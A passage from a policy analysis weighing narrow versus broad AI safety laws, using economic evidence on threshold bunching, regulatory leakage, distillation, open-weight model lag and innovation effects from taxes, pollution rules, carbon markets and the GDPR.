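Pakistani companies seem to have misreported a great deal. They paid either 35 percent of their profit or 0.5 percent of their sales, whichever was higher. The two taxes are equal when profit is 1.43 percent of sales. A company below that point gains nothing by exaggerating its costs, because its tax depends only on its sales. Waseem reports that companies clustered at almost exactly 1.43 percent. The cluster disappeared in 2008, when the government suspended the tax on sales, and moved to 2.86 percent in 2010, when the government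 set that tax at twice its earlier rate. Companies had almost no reason to change what they produced at this point, so the clustering must mostly reflect overstated costs.

Liu and colleagues found some signs that British companies underreported their sales, but they did not try to work out how much of the bunching was real and how much was false.

American livestock farms offer a closer parallel to AI safety, because their thresholds trigger environmental duties. Federal water pollution rules are stricter for farms with more than a set number of animals. The economists Stacy Sneeringer and Nigel Key found evidence that some farms stayed below the limits to avoid the stricter rules. A farm slightly below the limit produces nearly as much manure as one slightly above it, so the public can lose most of the protection the rules would have given if the farm had grown past the limit.

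### What makes bunching large or small

Bunching grows with the jump in cost at the threshold. In 2008, Pakistan gave wage earners the option of a new tax schedule with kinks instead of notches. Kleven and Waseem found that bunching disappeared where a notch had been removed, and that any bunching at the new kinks was too small to distinguish from chance.

The jump can also differ between firms at the same threshold. Suppose a British hairdresser with £81,000 in sales has to register for VAT and can't raise her prices. At a rate of 20 percent, she owes the government about £13,500, less any VAT she reclaims on supplies. A firm that sells to other registered businesses can add the tax to its prices, because its customers can claim it back. Liu and colleagues found that around 43 percent of companies below the threshold had registered by choice. Among companies that seemed unlikely to do so,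 the bunching estimate was about 1.4 in the industries that sold most to the public and 0.5 in those that sold least.

A firm's response to a size threshold depends on how much crossing it would add to the firm's costs. A law like California's SB 53 may add little for frontier developers that already had safety frameworks, but it would add more for a company with no safety team.

A firm's response also depends on how easily it can adjust the measured quantity. Kleven and Waseem attribute most of the difference in bunching between wage earners and the self-employed to the obstacles wage earners face, and only a little to how much each group wants to respond.

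Careful checks on firm size reduce bunching by making false reports riskier. In Pakistan, companies bunched more if they were small, borrowed little or sold to the public, all of which leave fewer records for officials to check. Strict enforcement of the duties has the opposite effect, because it gives firms more reason to stay below the threshold. Garicano and colleagues mention uneven enforcement as one possible reason why studies of similar employment rules in countries such as India and Italy found little bunching. False reporting would probably be most common where officials enforce the duties strictly but rarely check firm size.

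### Revenue, research spending and computation

AI laws and proposals use three main measures of size, and a company has some control over all of them.

Revenue is probably the hardest measure to misstate, because auditors and investors examine it. Holding it down is also expensive, because the company gives up sales. If AI companies responded about as strongly as French manufacturers, for whom the effect ended at about 59 employees, a $500 million threshold would hold back companies that could otherwise reach about $600 million. This estimate is rough, because an AI law could cost much more or much less relative to profit.

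Research spending is easier to adjust than revenue because a company decides how much to spend and has some choice in what it classifies as research. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a developer might divide its spending among several companies, but they point out that courts and regulators can already treat companies under common control as one in areas such as banking and labor law. They also expect attempts to split spending this way to be obvious, since so few companies are near the frontier.

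Those legal tools work against splitting but not against real cuts in spending. This could be a problem for the FRONTIER Act, because its spending figure includes security and evaluation. A company slightly above the $1 billion line for the middle tier could get below it by spending less on safety. The cut would have to last to make much difference, since the bill counts 36 months of spending.

Training computation may be the easiest measure for a developer to keep below a threshold while still building a very capable model. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that a model's abilities increasingly depend on other things, including how much computation it uses when answering a question. They also warn that uncertainty over what counts as training, such as whether to include a failed run, gives companies an incentive to keep their models just below the threshold. Regulators might then have to audit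 training practices at considerable expense.

Developers with less than $500 million in revenue take on only basic reporting duties when they cross California's computation threshold. Developers with more revenue take on all the main duties at once, so they have more reason to stay below the computation threshold.

There is no clear evidence so far that AI companies have bunched. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the incentive but give no example of a developer acting on it. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and New York's and Illinois's have not taken effect. Evidence may be hard to find later. The British study covered almost a million companies, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States. If two or three models appeared just below a threshold, nobody could tell from the numbers alone whether their developers were avoiding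 the law.

### Would a leading developer stay small?

The biggest AI developers surely gain too much from scale to stay below a size threshold. With a 10 percent profit margin, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would have to give up $950 million in profit to get its revenue below $500 million and avoid a $2 million cost. Similarly, French manufacturers that could grow well beyond 59 employees generally did so and accepted the rules.

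Fast growth has a similar effect on smaller developers. Suppose a company has $490 million in revenue this year and could double it next year. By staying below $500 million, it would save $2 million in compliance costs but give up about $48 million in profit. A company that is losing money while it builds a customer base may care even less about this year's compliance costs, because it is spending now to earn profits later.

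The objection is weaker for companies growing slowly near a threshold. There may be few of them, but they could still matter, since one developer with a dangerous model might do more harm than thousands of French manufacturers that stopped growing at 49 employees.

It is also weaker if the duties are heavy and the threshold is high. The top tier of the FRONTIER Act would cover developers with at least $5 billion in revenue that also spend at least $10 billion on AI. If its duties cost a company an extra $100 million a year, a developer with a 10 percent margin would make more profit with revenue just under $5 billion than with revenue anywhere between $5 billion and $6 billion. It would still have the middle tier's duties but would avoid continuous outside assessment.

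## Where does harmful activity go when only part of it is regulated?

A narrow rule can shift harmful activity to companies it doesn't cover, which economists call leakage. Suppose a rule makes covered companies cut their harmful output by 100 units. They raise their prices, some customers switch to exempt companies, and the exempt companies produce 30 more units. Total harmful output then falls by only 70 units.

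The benefit also depends on how harmful the exempt output is. If each exempt unit does twice as much harm as a covered one, the extra 30 units cancel out 60 units of the reduction, and the benefit falls to 40. If each exempt unit does more than about 3.3 times as much harm, the rule increases total harm. But if each does only half as much harm, the benefit is 85, so a rule can achieve most of its purpose even when a good deal of activity shifts to exempt output.

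### Polluting plants under stricter air rules

Under the US Clean Air Act, the government decides each year which counties meet national air quality standards. Polluting plants face stricter rules in counties that fail. As Curtis (2018) explains, existing plants there must install pollution controls. Anyone who builds or expands a plant must also meet a tighter limit, go through a long review and obtain an offsetting cut for every new ton of emissions. Economists can therefore compare similar plants under different rules.

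Becker and Henderson found in *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries* that stricter rules in counties that failed air quality standards reduced the number of new polluting plants there by 26 to 45 percent. The effect was largest in industries with big plants, because officials regulated those plants most strictly. Production shifted toward single-plant firms, which faced less regulation.

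Polluting activity also moved to cleaner and less populated counties, according to Becker and Henderson's 1997 working paper, which used plant data from 1963 to 1992. This may have reduced the harm from each ton of pollution, since fewer people live near a rural plant. But Becker and Henderson concluded that the shift to small plants and the exemptions for large old plants both contributed to environmental damage.

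In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, Greenstone (2002) used 1.75 million observations of manufacturing plants to measure how the rules affected their growth, accounting for lasting differences between plants and for events that affected a whole industry or county. Greenstone found that from 1972 to 1987, polluting industries in the strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs, $37 billion in capital and $75 billion in output (in 1987 dollars) compared with those in the other counties. These losses were modest relative to the size of US manufacturing.

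These are relative losses, so they don't show how much activity the country lost. If a strict county and a lenient one each have 1,000 factory jobs, and 100 jobs move from the first to the second, the strict county ends up 200 jobs behind although no job has disappeared. Both studies are good evidence that strict local rules discourage local industry. Neither gives a leakage rate, because that would require comparing the pollution avoided in the strict counties with the pollution added elsewhere.

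### Electricity from across the state line

Electricity moves more easily than a factory, because a Californian utility can buy it from another state over existing power lines. Fowlie (2007), in *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, simulated a cap on emissions from California's power plants that exempted plants outside the state. In the simulation, the partial rule achieved about a third of the reduction of a complete rule, at more than twice the cost per ton.

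Suppose the complete rule cuts 90 tons at $10 per ton, for a total of $900, while the partial rule cuts 30 tons at more than $20 per ton, for a total of over $600. The exemption then gives up two-thirds of the benefit to save less than a third of the cost.

However, Fowlie also shows that in an industry with only a few producers, regulating only some firms can do more good than regulating all of them. For example, if the regulated firms are the dirtier ones, customers who leave them will buy from cleaner rivals.

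When California set up its carbon market, it made electricity importers responsible for the emissions from the power they sold in the state, in order to limit leakage (Lo Prete, Tyagi and Hohl, 2018). A similar program in the northeastern and mid-Atlantic states regulates only the power plants inside those states. Leakage can still occur under California's approach, because an out-of-state company that owns a dam and a coal plant can sell the dam's power to California and the coal plant's power to neighboring states, leaving total emissions unchanged.

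Governments can also reduce leakage by lowering the cost of compliance. *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, 2012) found that leakage to foreign competitors offset some of the US cement industry's cuts in emissions. Policies designed to limit leakage and large producers' market power could still leave the public better off.

One such design pays firms back for each ton of cement they produce. Suppose a carbon charge costs a plant $40 per ton of cement and the government returns $32 per ton. The plant's costs rise by only $8 per ton, so it loses few customers to imports. It still has a reason to reduce its emissions, because it would pay less in carbon charges and receive the same $32. A comparable policy for AI might have a public institute test models for free. Developers would have less reason to avoid the law but would still have to fix the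 faults the institute found.

### Strict rules for new plants and exemptions for old ones

Activity can also leak from new equipment to old. *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) studied New Source Review, a program that required new coal-fired power plants to install costly pollution controls but exempted existing plants. An existing plant lost its exemption if its owner made "major modifications".

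This gave owners a reason to keep old, dirty plants running longer, because replacements would be so expensive, and to put off improvements that officials might treat as major modifications. In theory, both responses could increase pollution for a time.

Bushnell and Wolfram found some evidence that the risk of enforcement reduced investment in the old plants, but no discernible effect on how the plants operated. The exemption therefore seems to have distorted investment, but their study doesn't show that this made the air dirtier. Research on similar rules supports the prediction that owners keep old equipment for longer, which makes reducing pollution more expensive. Only some of that research found that environmental progress slowed.

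An AI law that required heavy testing only for new models would give developers a similar reason to keep upgrading old ones. The effect would probably be smaller than for power plants, because a coal plant can run for decades while a leading AI model is out of date within months. California's SB 53 also makes it harder to avoid regulation this way, because its threshold includes the computation a developer uses for later modifications.

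### Why Europe's carbon market leaked little

The European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005, requires power stations and large industrial plants to hold a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. *The joint impact of the European Union emissions trading system on carbon emissions and economic performance* (Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans, 2023) compares covered plants with similar plants outside the market, before and after it began. The paper uses emissions records from France, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom, and company accounts from all the countries in the market.

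"The Joint Impact of the European Union Emissions Trading System on Carbon Emissions and Economic Performance" found that the EU's carbon market reduced emissions at covered plants by about 10 percent between 2005 and 2012. The market did not reduce regulated companies' profits or employment, and their revenue and fixed assets increased. This suggests that they did not move much of their production abroad, which should have lowered their revenue. The evidence is indirect because the study did not measure emissions from foreign competitors.

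Avoiding the carbon market would have saved most companies little money in those years. Governments gave industrial companies most of their permits free, and permits were often cheap. A company that closed a plant generally lost its free permits, which gave it another reason to stay. Moving a steelworks to another country is also very expensive. A carbon market with high prices and no free permits might push more emissions abroad.

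### Why AI training and AI use leak differently

Training a frontier model, like running a steelworks, is hard to move abroad. It requires thousands of chips, a large supply of electricity and scarce specialists, so a developer would gain little by relocating to avoid a law as light as SB 53. A much heavier law might make moving worthwhile.

If a developer closes a fraudster's account, the fraudster can open one with another company within minutes or download a model and run it himself. The other model might be weaker, so each attempt would do less harm, but he might also be harder to catch because nobody is monitoring what he does. This leakage could therefore leave most of a rule's benefit intact or remove nearly all of it.

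Some AI abilities would also spread even if nothing were regulated. If a developer the law doesn't cover would have matched today's best model in four months anyway, the law did not cause that, so it isn't strictly leakage. But the effect on safety is much the same, because the law can contain a danger only until someone it doesn't cover has the same ability.

### Cheaper AI

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of reaching a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

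At the average rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year. The price falls fastest soon after a model first reaches a given score, by about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition drives the price down. They warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

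The estimate covers the cost of running models, so it shows how quickly more people can afford an ability, but not how quickly more companies can build it. Training that takes less compute would be a bigger problem for a law with a compute threshold. Suppose a developer needs 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model with a dangerous ability today, and better methods cut that amount by two-thirds in a year. Another developer could then build an equally dangerous model with about 7 × 10^25 operations, below the 10^26 threshold in the state laws.

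### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Users can then remove its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor these users or take the model back.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

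Other measures give longer lags for the best open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking and other cyber abilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from an organization that promotes open models, estimates a lag of 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a longer lag on those with private questions.

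| Source | What it measures | Lag behind proprietary models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model on a general index, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Average on a general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber abilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
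| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |

The difference between public and private tests may arise because developers can prepare a model for questions they have already seen. If so, the general indexes could make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Both suggest that defenders have somewhat longer than 93 days between when a new ability first appears and when an open-weight model has it.

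Narrow laws cover some open-weight developers. Amazon's revenue is far above $500 million, so the main duties in California's law would apply to it if it trained Ergo with more than 10^26 operations. But those duties would not bind everyone who downloads the weights.

Most people can't run the largest open-weight models at home, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If that pattern continues, regulating a few developers or cloud companies can delay access to an ability but not prevent it permanently.

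### Distillation

A company can also catch up through distillation, by training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This is a common way to make smaller, cheaper models. It becomes a policy problem when a company not covered by a safety law uses it to gain abilities from a covered company's model, because the new model may lack the original's safeguards and its developer may have none of the legal duties.

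In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models without permission since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the critical core" of these companies' development work and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They accepted that distillation is also a legitimate research technique.

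The agencies said the practice shortened development times and made training cheaper. They called DeepSeek's publicly quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of data obtained from American models.

The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. This doesn't disprove the general accusation, but it is a reason to be careful with the specific claims.

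China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, according to *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The ministry said distillation was a neutral and common technique that American companies also used, including on Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies on these grounds.

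People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese AI models narrow the gap with US ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a US official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had become a mainstream industrial practice, but this doesn't show how much of the progress came from it.

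Distillation isn't generally illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models to build competitors. At talks in July, Chinese officials said they were willing to act where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. AsiaOne also reports that distillation could weaken US limits on chip exports, because a developer that learns from an American model can achieve more with the chips it has. But distillation can't copy all of the stronger model's abilities, and it still requires considerable computing power.

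Narrow regulation could reduce distillation, because the company copying a model depends on access to the original. A law could require a few frontier developers to look for suspicious patterns in how customers use their models and to share warnings with one another. The US agencies already recommend both measures. Small American deployers could contribute much less, since most see only their own customers.

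### Does a narrow rule buy enough time?

Supporters of narrow regulation can accept that dangerous abilities will spread and still argue that the law should focus on the companies where those abilities first appear, because even a short delay in their spread gives defenders some time to prepare.

The value of this time depends partly on how other developers catch up. Suppose that in January a frontier developer finishes a model much better at hacking than any before it. Without a law, the developer releases the model immediately, and an open-weight model matches it in May. Now suppose a law requires two months of testing, so the release moves to March. If the open-weight developer must distill the released model to catch up, its version arrives in July, and defenders have six months to prepare instead of four. If that developer is progressing independently, its version still arrives in May.

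The disagreement about distillation therefore affects how useful a delay would be. If the US official is right that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers have narrowed the gap, slowing releases in the United States would also slow Chinese developers. If distillation is only one factor, a delay would mostly reduce the American lead. Even then, the law might help defenders by requiring the developer to tell them about the danger in January, so they could use all four months.

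Defenders would also have to work quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. A law on frontier developers can no longer keep that ability from criminals, but software makers can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

A narrow rule only delays each danger, but it can be useful again whenever a frontier developer creates a more capable model. Some of its benefits don't depend on containing the spread of dangerous abilities. If a developer has to isolate its tests from the internet, its experimental models are less likely to attack real organizations, whatever its competitors do. Narrow rules are less useful for abilities that are already common, where resilience and duties on particular uses help more.

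### Would a broad national rule stop leakage abroad?

A broad national rule could reduce leakage within a country, but it would do little about leakage to other countries. In the earlier example, where exempt firms add 30 units, suppose 20 come from small domestic firms and 10 from foreign ones. Extending the rule to every domestic firm could remove the 20 but would not remove the 10, and foreign firms might produce more as customers left the small domestic firms too.

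Broad rules have one advantage when foreign models enter the country, which is that duties on deployers apply wherever the model was made. An employer in Colorado that uses Kimi K3.1 Pro to rank job applicants must give the same notices as one that uses an American model. These duties protect the applicants, but they don't protect a Colorado hospital from a criminal overseas who uses the same model to attack it.

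A government can also make access to its market conditional on following its rules, as California did with imported electricity. The EU's AI Act does this by covering models that companies offer in the EU, wherever they were developed. This gives a developer that wants European customers a good reason to comply. But a foreign group that posts weights online may have no European office or income for officials to act against, and anyone can copy the weights to another website.

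Banning open-weight models in one country would have a similar limitation. Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban could have stopped American companies from publishing weights, but people abroad could still have used Chinese models to attack American targets. Law-abiding American businesses would have lost access to cheap models.

To reduce leakage abroad, a country would have to restrict what foreign developers need, such as advanced chips, or reach agreements with their governments. Agreements would be more useful for harms that both sides fear. Xinhua reports that the American and Chinese heads of state have agreed to hold government talks on AI. The two countries might agree more easily on isolating dangerous tests than on distillation, which China defends as normal practice and American officials say may sometimes be theft.

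## How does each approach affect innovation?

Besides moving harmful activity elsewhere, regulation can slow useful innovation. Companies that must comply may do less research, entrepreneurs may launch fewer companies or products, and customers may adopt the technology more slowly. The main risk of narrow, heavy rules is less research at the companies they cover and at those near the threshold. Broad, light rules are more likely to reduce the number of new companies and products and slow adoption, because they reach small firms, for which even a modest fixed cost can outweigh the gain from something new.

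These effects can also reinforce one another. If a rule makes employers reluctant to buy hiring software, the companies that develop it earn less and have less to spend on research. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect rules on the uses of AI to slow model development in this way, even if those rules place no duties on developers. Heavy duties on developers could also slow adoption by raising prices for every customer.

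### Patents at French firms near 50 employees

French firms often stop growing just short of 50 employees, where many employment rules begin to apply. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied whether these firms also stop inventing. They matched patents to tax records from 1994 to 2007 for 182,347 firms that had 10 to 100 employees at the start. Only about 4,100 of them ever applied for a patent.

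The share of firms with a patent rose steadily with size, dipped just below 50 employees, and rose more slowly above that. The dip alone is weak evidence, because firms that stay just below 50 may differ in other ways, such as having less ambitious owners.

Aghion and his co-authors looked at how firms reacted to changes in demand abroad. A boom in Chinese demand for cars, for example, made growth and invention more profitable for French firms that already exported cars to China. Among about 20,600 exporting manufacturers, such booms generally led to more patents two years later, but firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for each firm's own trend in patenting, so lasting differences between firms probably don't explain it.

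The rules seem to have discouraged only minor inventions. There was hardly any dip in the most important patents, the 10 percent that later patents cited most. Suppose crossing the threshold costs €12,000 a year. For a firm with 48 employees, an improvement that adds €10,000 in profit but requires two more workers isn't worth making, while a breakthrough that adds €200,000 is.

### From French firms to a national loss

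Aghion and colleagues estimated the effect on the whole country with a model in which each successful invention gives a firm one more product to sell. They treated the employment rules as a tax on the profits of every firm above the threshold. The tax reduces what a large firm gains from a new product, so the firm does less research relative to its size.

They worked out the tax rate from the slower rise in patenting above the threshold. Among firms with at least 50 employees, patenting rose with size at 94.9 percent of the rate among firms with fewer than 45. In the model, this ratio equals:

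(1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1))

Here τ is the tax rate, and η measures how quickly research costs rise as a firm tries to invent more. Earlier research on firms of similar size suggested an η of 1.5, which makes the exponent 2. So (1 − τ)² is 0.949, and the tax is about 2.6 percent.

In the model, this tax reduces national innovation by 5.7 percent, which lowers France's yearly growth from about 1.7 to 1.6 percent. The public loses the equivalent of at least 2.2 percent of its consumption, in addition to the losses from lower production and employment that earlier research estimated. About 80 percent of the lost innovation comes from firms doing less research for their size, and about 10 percent from fewer new firms.

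The national figure is much less certain than the dip in patenting, as the results under other assumptions show.

| Assumption | Loss of national innovation |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 5.7% |
| Research costs rise more slowly (η of 1.3) | 9.2% |
| Research costs rise more quickly (η of 2) | 2.9% |
| Tax of 0.5% | About 1% |
| Tax of 4.6% | About 10.5% |
| Firms choose between minor inventions and breakthroughs | 5.3% |

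The range for the tax reflects only statistical uncertainty, and half of the researchers' simulations fell outside it. The method also assumes that the employment rules caused the slower rise in patenting among larger firms. In support of this assumption, Aghion and his co-authors found no similar slowdown in British and American data, where no comparable rules begin at 50 employees. They did not measure the benefits of the rules, such as greater security for workers.

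The important finding for AI is that most of the loss comes from the continuing burden on firms above the threshold. A flat cost of $2 million a year doesn't change what a large developer gains from its next model. But a law that requires $20 million of testing for each new model, or delays each release by two months, makes every new model less profitable. A narrow law with flat duties might therefore discourage a few companies near the threshold and have little effect on leading developers' research, while duties that apply to each model would affect the leading developers too.

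The result for major patents is mildly reassuring, since a new frontier model can earn far more than it costs to comply with regulation. But French firms with 50 employees are not much like frontier AI developers.

### Low-carbon patents under the EU carbon market

Regulation can also encourage research. *Environmental policy and directed technological change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) found that the EU carbon market led participating companies to patent more low-carbon technology.

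The carbon market covers plants above a certain size, such as glassworks that can melt more than 20 tonnes a day, so two similar companies can face different rules because one has a slightly larger plant. Calel and Dechezleprêtre matched 3,428 covered companies with 4,373 others in the same countries and industries that had similar sales, ages and patent records. They compared how each group's patenting changed between 2000–2004 and 2005–2009, the first five years of the market.

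The matched companies in the market filed 316 low-carbon patents in those five years. Calel and Dechezleprêtre estimate that they would have filed 232 without the market, an increase of about 36 percent, with a wide margin of error from 20 to 69 percent. For all 5,568 covered companies in their data, they estimate an increase of about 9 percent. The percentage is smaller because the companies without a match already filed far more low-carbon patents.

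The matched companies' other patents also rose, by about 2 percent, so this research did not displace other work. But the effect across Europe was small. The carbon market added less than 1 percent to all low-carbon patents at the European Patent Office and accounted for only about 2 percent of the surge in such patents after 2005. Calel and Dechezleprêtre also found no convincing evidence of an effect on 12,000 other companies that probably bought or sold the technology.

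### Why both results can hold

Companies have good reason to invent things that lower their costs. In the carbon market, a technique that cuts emissions by 1,000 tons a year saves a company €10,000 a year if permits cost €10 per ton, roughly the average price in those years. In France, any invention that helped a firm grow past 50 employees brought new costs, including a works council, which no invention could make cheaper.

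However, French firms could avoid the employment rules by needing fewer workers. When demand rose, firms just below the threshold were more likely to patent labor-saving automation, though they filed fewer patents of other kinds. In both cases, regulation made something more expensive, and companies looked for ways to use less of it.

An AI law could direct research toward safety if safer models reduced a developer's costs. Under a duty of care like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, a developer might have to pay damages after a disaster, so a better way to detect dangerous behavior would reduce its expected damages. Under the lighter SB 53, publishing a safety framework costs about the same whether the safeguards are good or bad. The heavier law might therefore encourage more safety research than SB 53, which might mostly add paperwork, though publicity could embarrass a company into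 improving.

Officials can measure carbon emissions much more easily than the danger from a model, which weakens the comparison. If a law rewarded developers for passing a particular test, they might focus their research on passing it.

### The GDPR and mobile apps

The closest digital precedent for a broad AI law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018. It covers organizations anywhere that handle the personal data of people in the EU. People can ask to see, correct or erase their data, and websites and apps often need consent to track them. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The GDPR is broad but not light, so it is a better guide to the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems than to Colorado's notices.

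*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and launches of new apps then fell by 47 percent.

The apps that disappeared were probably little loss to users, because they accounted for only about 3 percent of all use. The missing launches could matter more if nobody knows in advance which apps will succeed. About 5 percent of new apps reached 100,000 installations within a year, so 1,000 launches would normally produce about 50 such hits. Losing 470 of those launches would eliminate about 24 hits if developers couldn't predict success at all, but none if they could predict it perfectly and dropped only the least promising apps.

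The data were closer to the second case. The number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, and new apps' use relative to the size of the market fell by 45 percent. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law would reduce the value consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run. The estimate assumes that launches stay at the lower level and that the missing apps would have been as good, on average, as the others.

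### Was the GDPR responsible?

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argue that Google removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to meet a newer technical standard. It was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. The number of apps began to fall sharply in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect, and more than 116,000 disappeared in one day. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no similar drop.

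This criticism seriously weakens the claim that the GDPR caused a third of apps to disappear. Janßen and her co-authors point out that apps requesting sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps requesting none, but Google's removals could also have produced that pattern.

The fall in new launches is harder to dismiss, because launches also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up can't explain. But launches began to fall in both stores before the law took effect. Developers may have been preparing for the law, or the app market may have been maturing.

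Janßen and her co-authors could not find a comparison group that could settle the question. In the year after the law took effect, 42 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 38 to 50 percent of apps from six countries outside the EU, including Japan and India. Either the law affected developers almost everywhere or something else caused the apps to disappear.

The researchers also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. This is good evidence that the law stopped some products, but it doesn't show that the law halved launches. The survey may understate the effect because it missed developers who had left the market and apps that nobody started to develop.

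### How a broad rule can favor large suppliers

Customers may respond to a broad rule by choosing larger suppliers, even if the rule treats all suppliers alike. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018 and recorded which outside companies each site used for services such as advertising, video and counting visitors.

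One week after the GDPR took effect, websites were using 15 percent fewer web technology suppliers. They tended to keep the largest ones, especially Google and Facebook, and the market became 17 percent more concentrated. The increase did not depend on whether a site asked its visitors for consent, so Johnson and colleagues conclude that the websites' choices caused it, not the visitors'. Sharing data with a supplier carries some legal risk, and a large supplier may offer a better product or seem more likely to comply.

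By the end of 2018, both measures had returned to their earlier levels overall, but in advertising, use of suppliers was still 6 percent lower and the market 6 percent more concentrated. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided that they could safely ignore the law. The number of suppliers per site had also been growing for more than a decade, so it might have been higher by the end of 2018 without the law. The study is strong evidence that websites suddenly moved to large suppliers, but weak evidence that the change lasted.

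An employer worried about a new AI law might buy hiring software from a famous company instead of from a start-up. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a narrow law with a high spending threshold would do less to concentrate the market, because small companies would have no duties under it. Whether a narrow law also protects the biggest developers from competition depends largely on where legislators set the threshold.

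How a law calculates fines may also affect which companies stay in a market. Under the GDPR, websites with a small share of EU visitors dropped more suppliers than those with a large share. Johnson and his co-authors suspect this happened because the law bases its largest fines on worldwide revenue. Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year, of which only $20 million comes from the EU. A 4 percent fine would be $40 million, or two years of its EU revenue. Fines under the AI Act also depend on worldwide revenue, so an AI company with few European customers might withdraw from Europe instead of complying.

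### The value of privacy

Counts of lost apps and suppliers don't measure what the GDPR was meant to achieve. When a website drops a supplier, one fewer company receives data about its visitors. Some of the missing apps may also have been harmful. The Oxford researchers describe near-copies of popular paid apps that added advertising trackers and took customers from the original developers.

Janßen and her co-authors measured an app's value by how much people used it, which they acknowledge misses some of the benefits of privacy. Suppose a woman gets $5 of value from a flashlight app that sells her location, and the sale later costs her $8 without her knowledge. If the app disappears, they would count a loss of $5, although she is $3 better off.

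The direct evidence suggests a modest improvement in privacy. The share of new apps requesting at least one sensitive permission, such as access to a user's contacts or location, fell from about 50 percent before the GDPR to about 44 percent after it. Among all apps, weighted by use, the share fell from 75 to 71 percent. Part of the decline had begun before the law. None of these studies put a monetary value on the improvement, so they can't show whether the GDPR did more harm than good.

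The same problem will arise with AI laws. If Colorado employers stop using 100 hiring tools, the public's loss depends on how many of those tools were accurate and fair.

### What complying with AI laws might cost

Nobody can yet measure what the main broad AI laws cost, because Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk duties have not taken effect. But the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's comments on Colorado's draft rules indicate where a fairly light law could become expensive.

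The draft would require a deployer to name the sources of the personal data it used, including specific data brokers, courts and employers. Crenshaw wants businesses to be able to list categories instead, such as "public records". If a lender refused 10,000 applicants a year and spent 20 minutes tracing the sources for each, at $45 an hour, the work would cost $150,000 a year. A single list of categories might cover every applicant and cost almost nothing to reuse.

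But under the cheaper rule, an applicant who lost a loan because of a mistaken court record would learn only that the lender had used public records, and might not know which court to ask for a correction. Software that recorded each source automatically could reduce the cost while still identifying the court, though small lenders might have to buy it.

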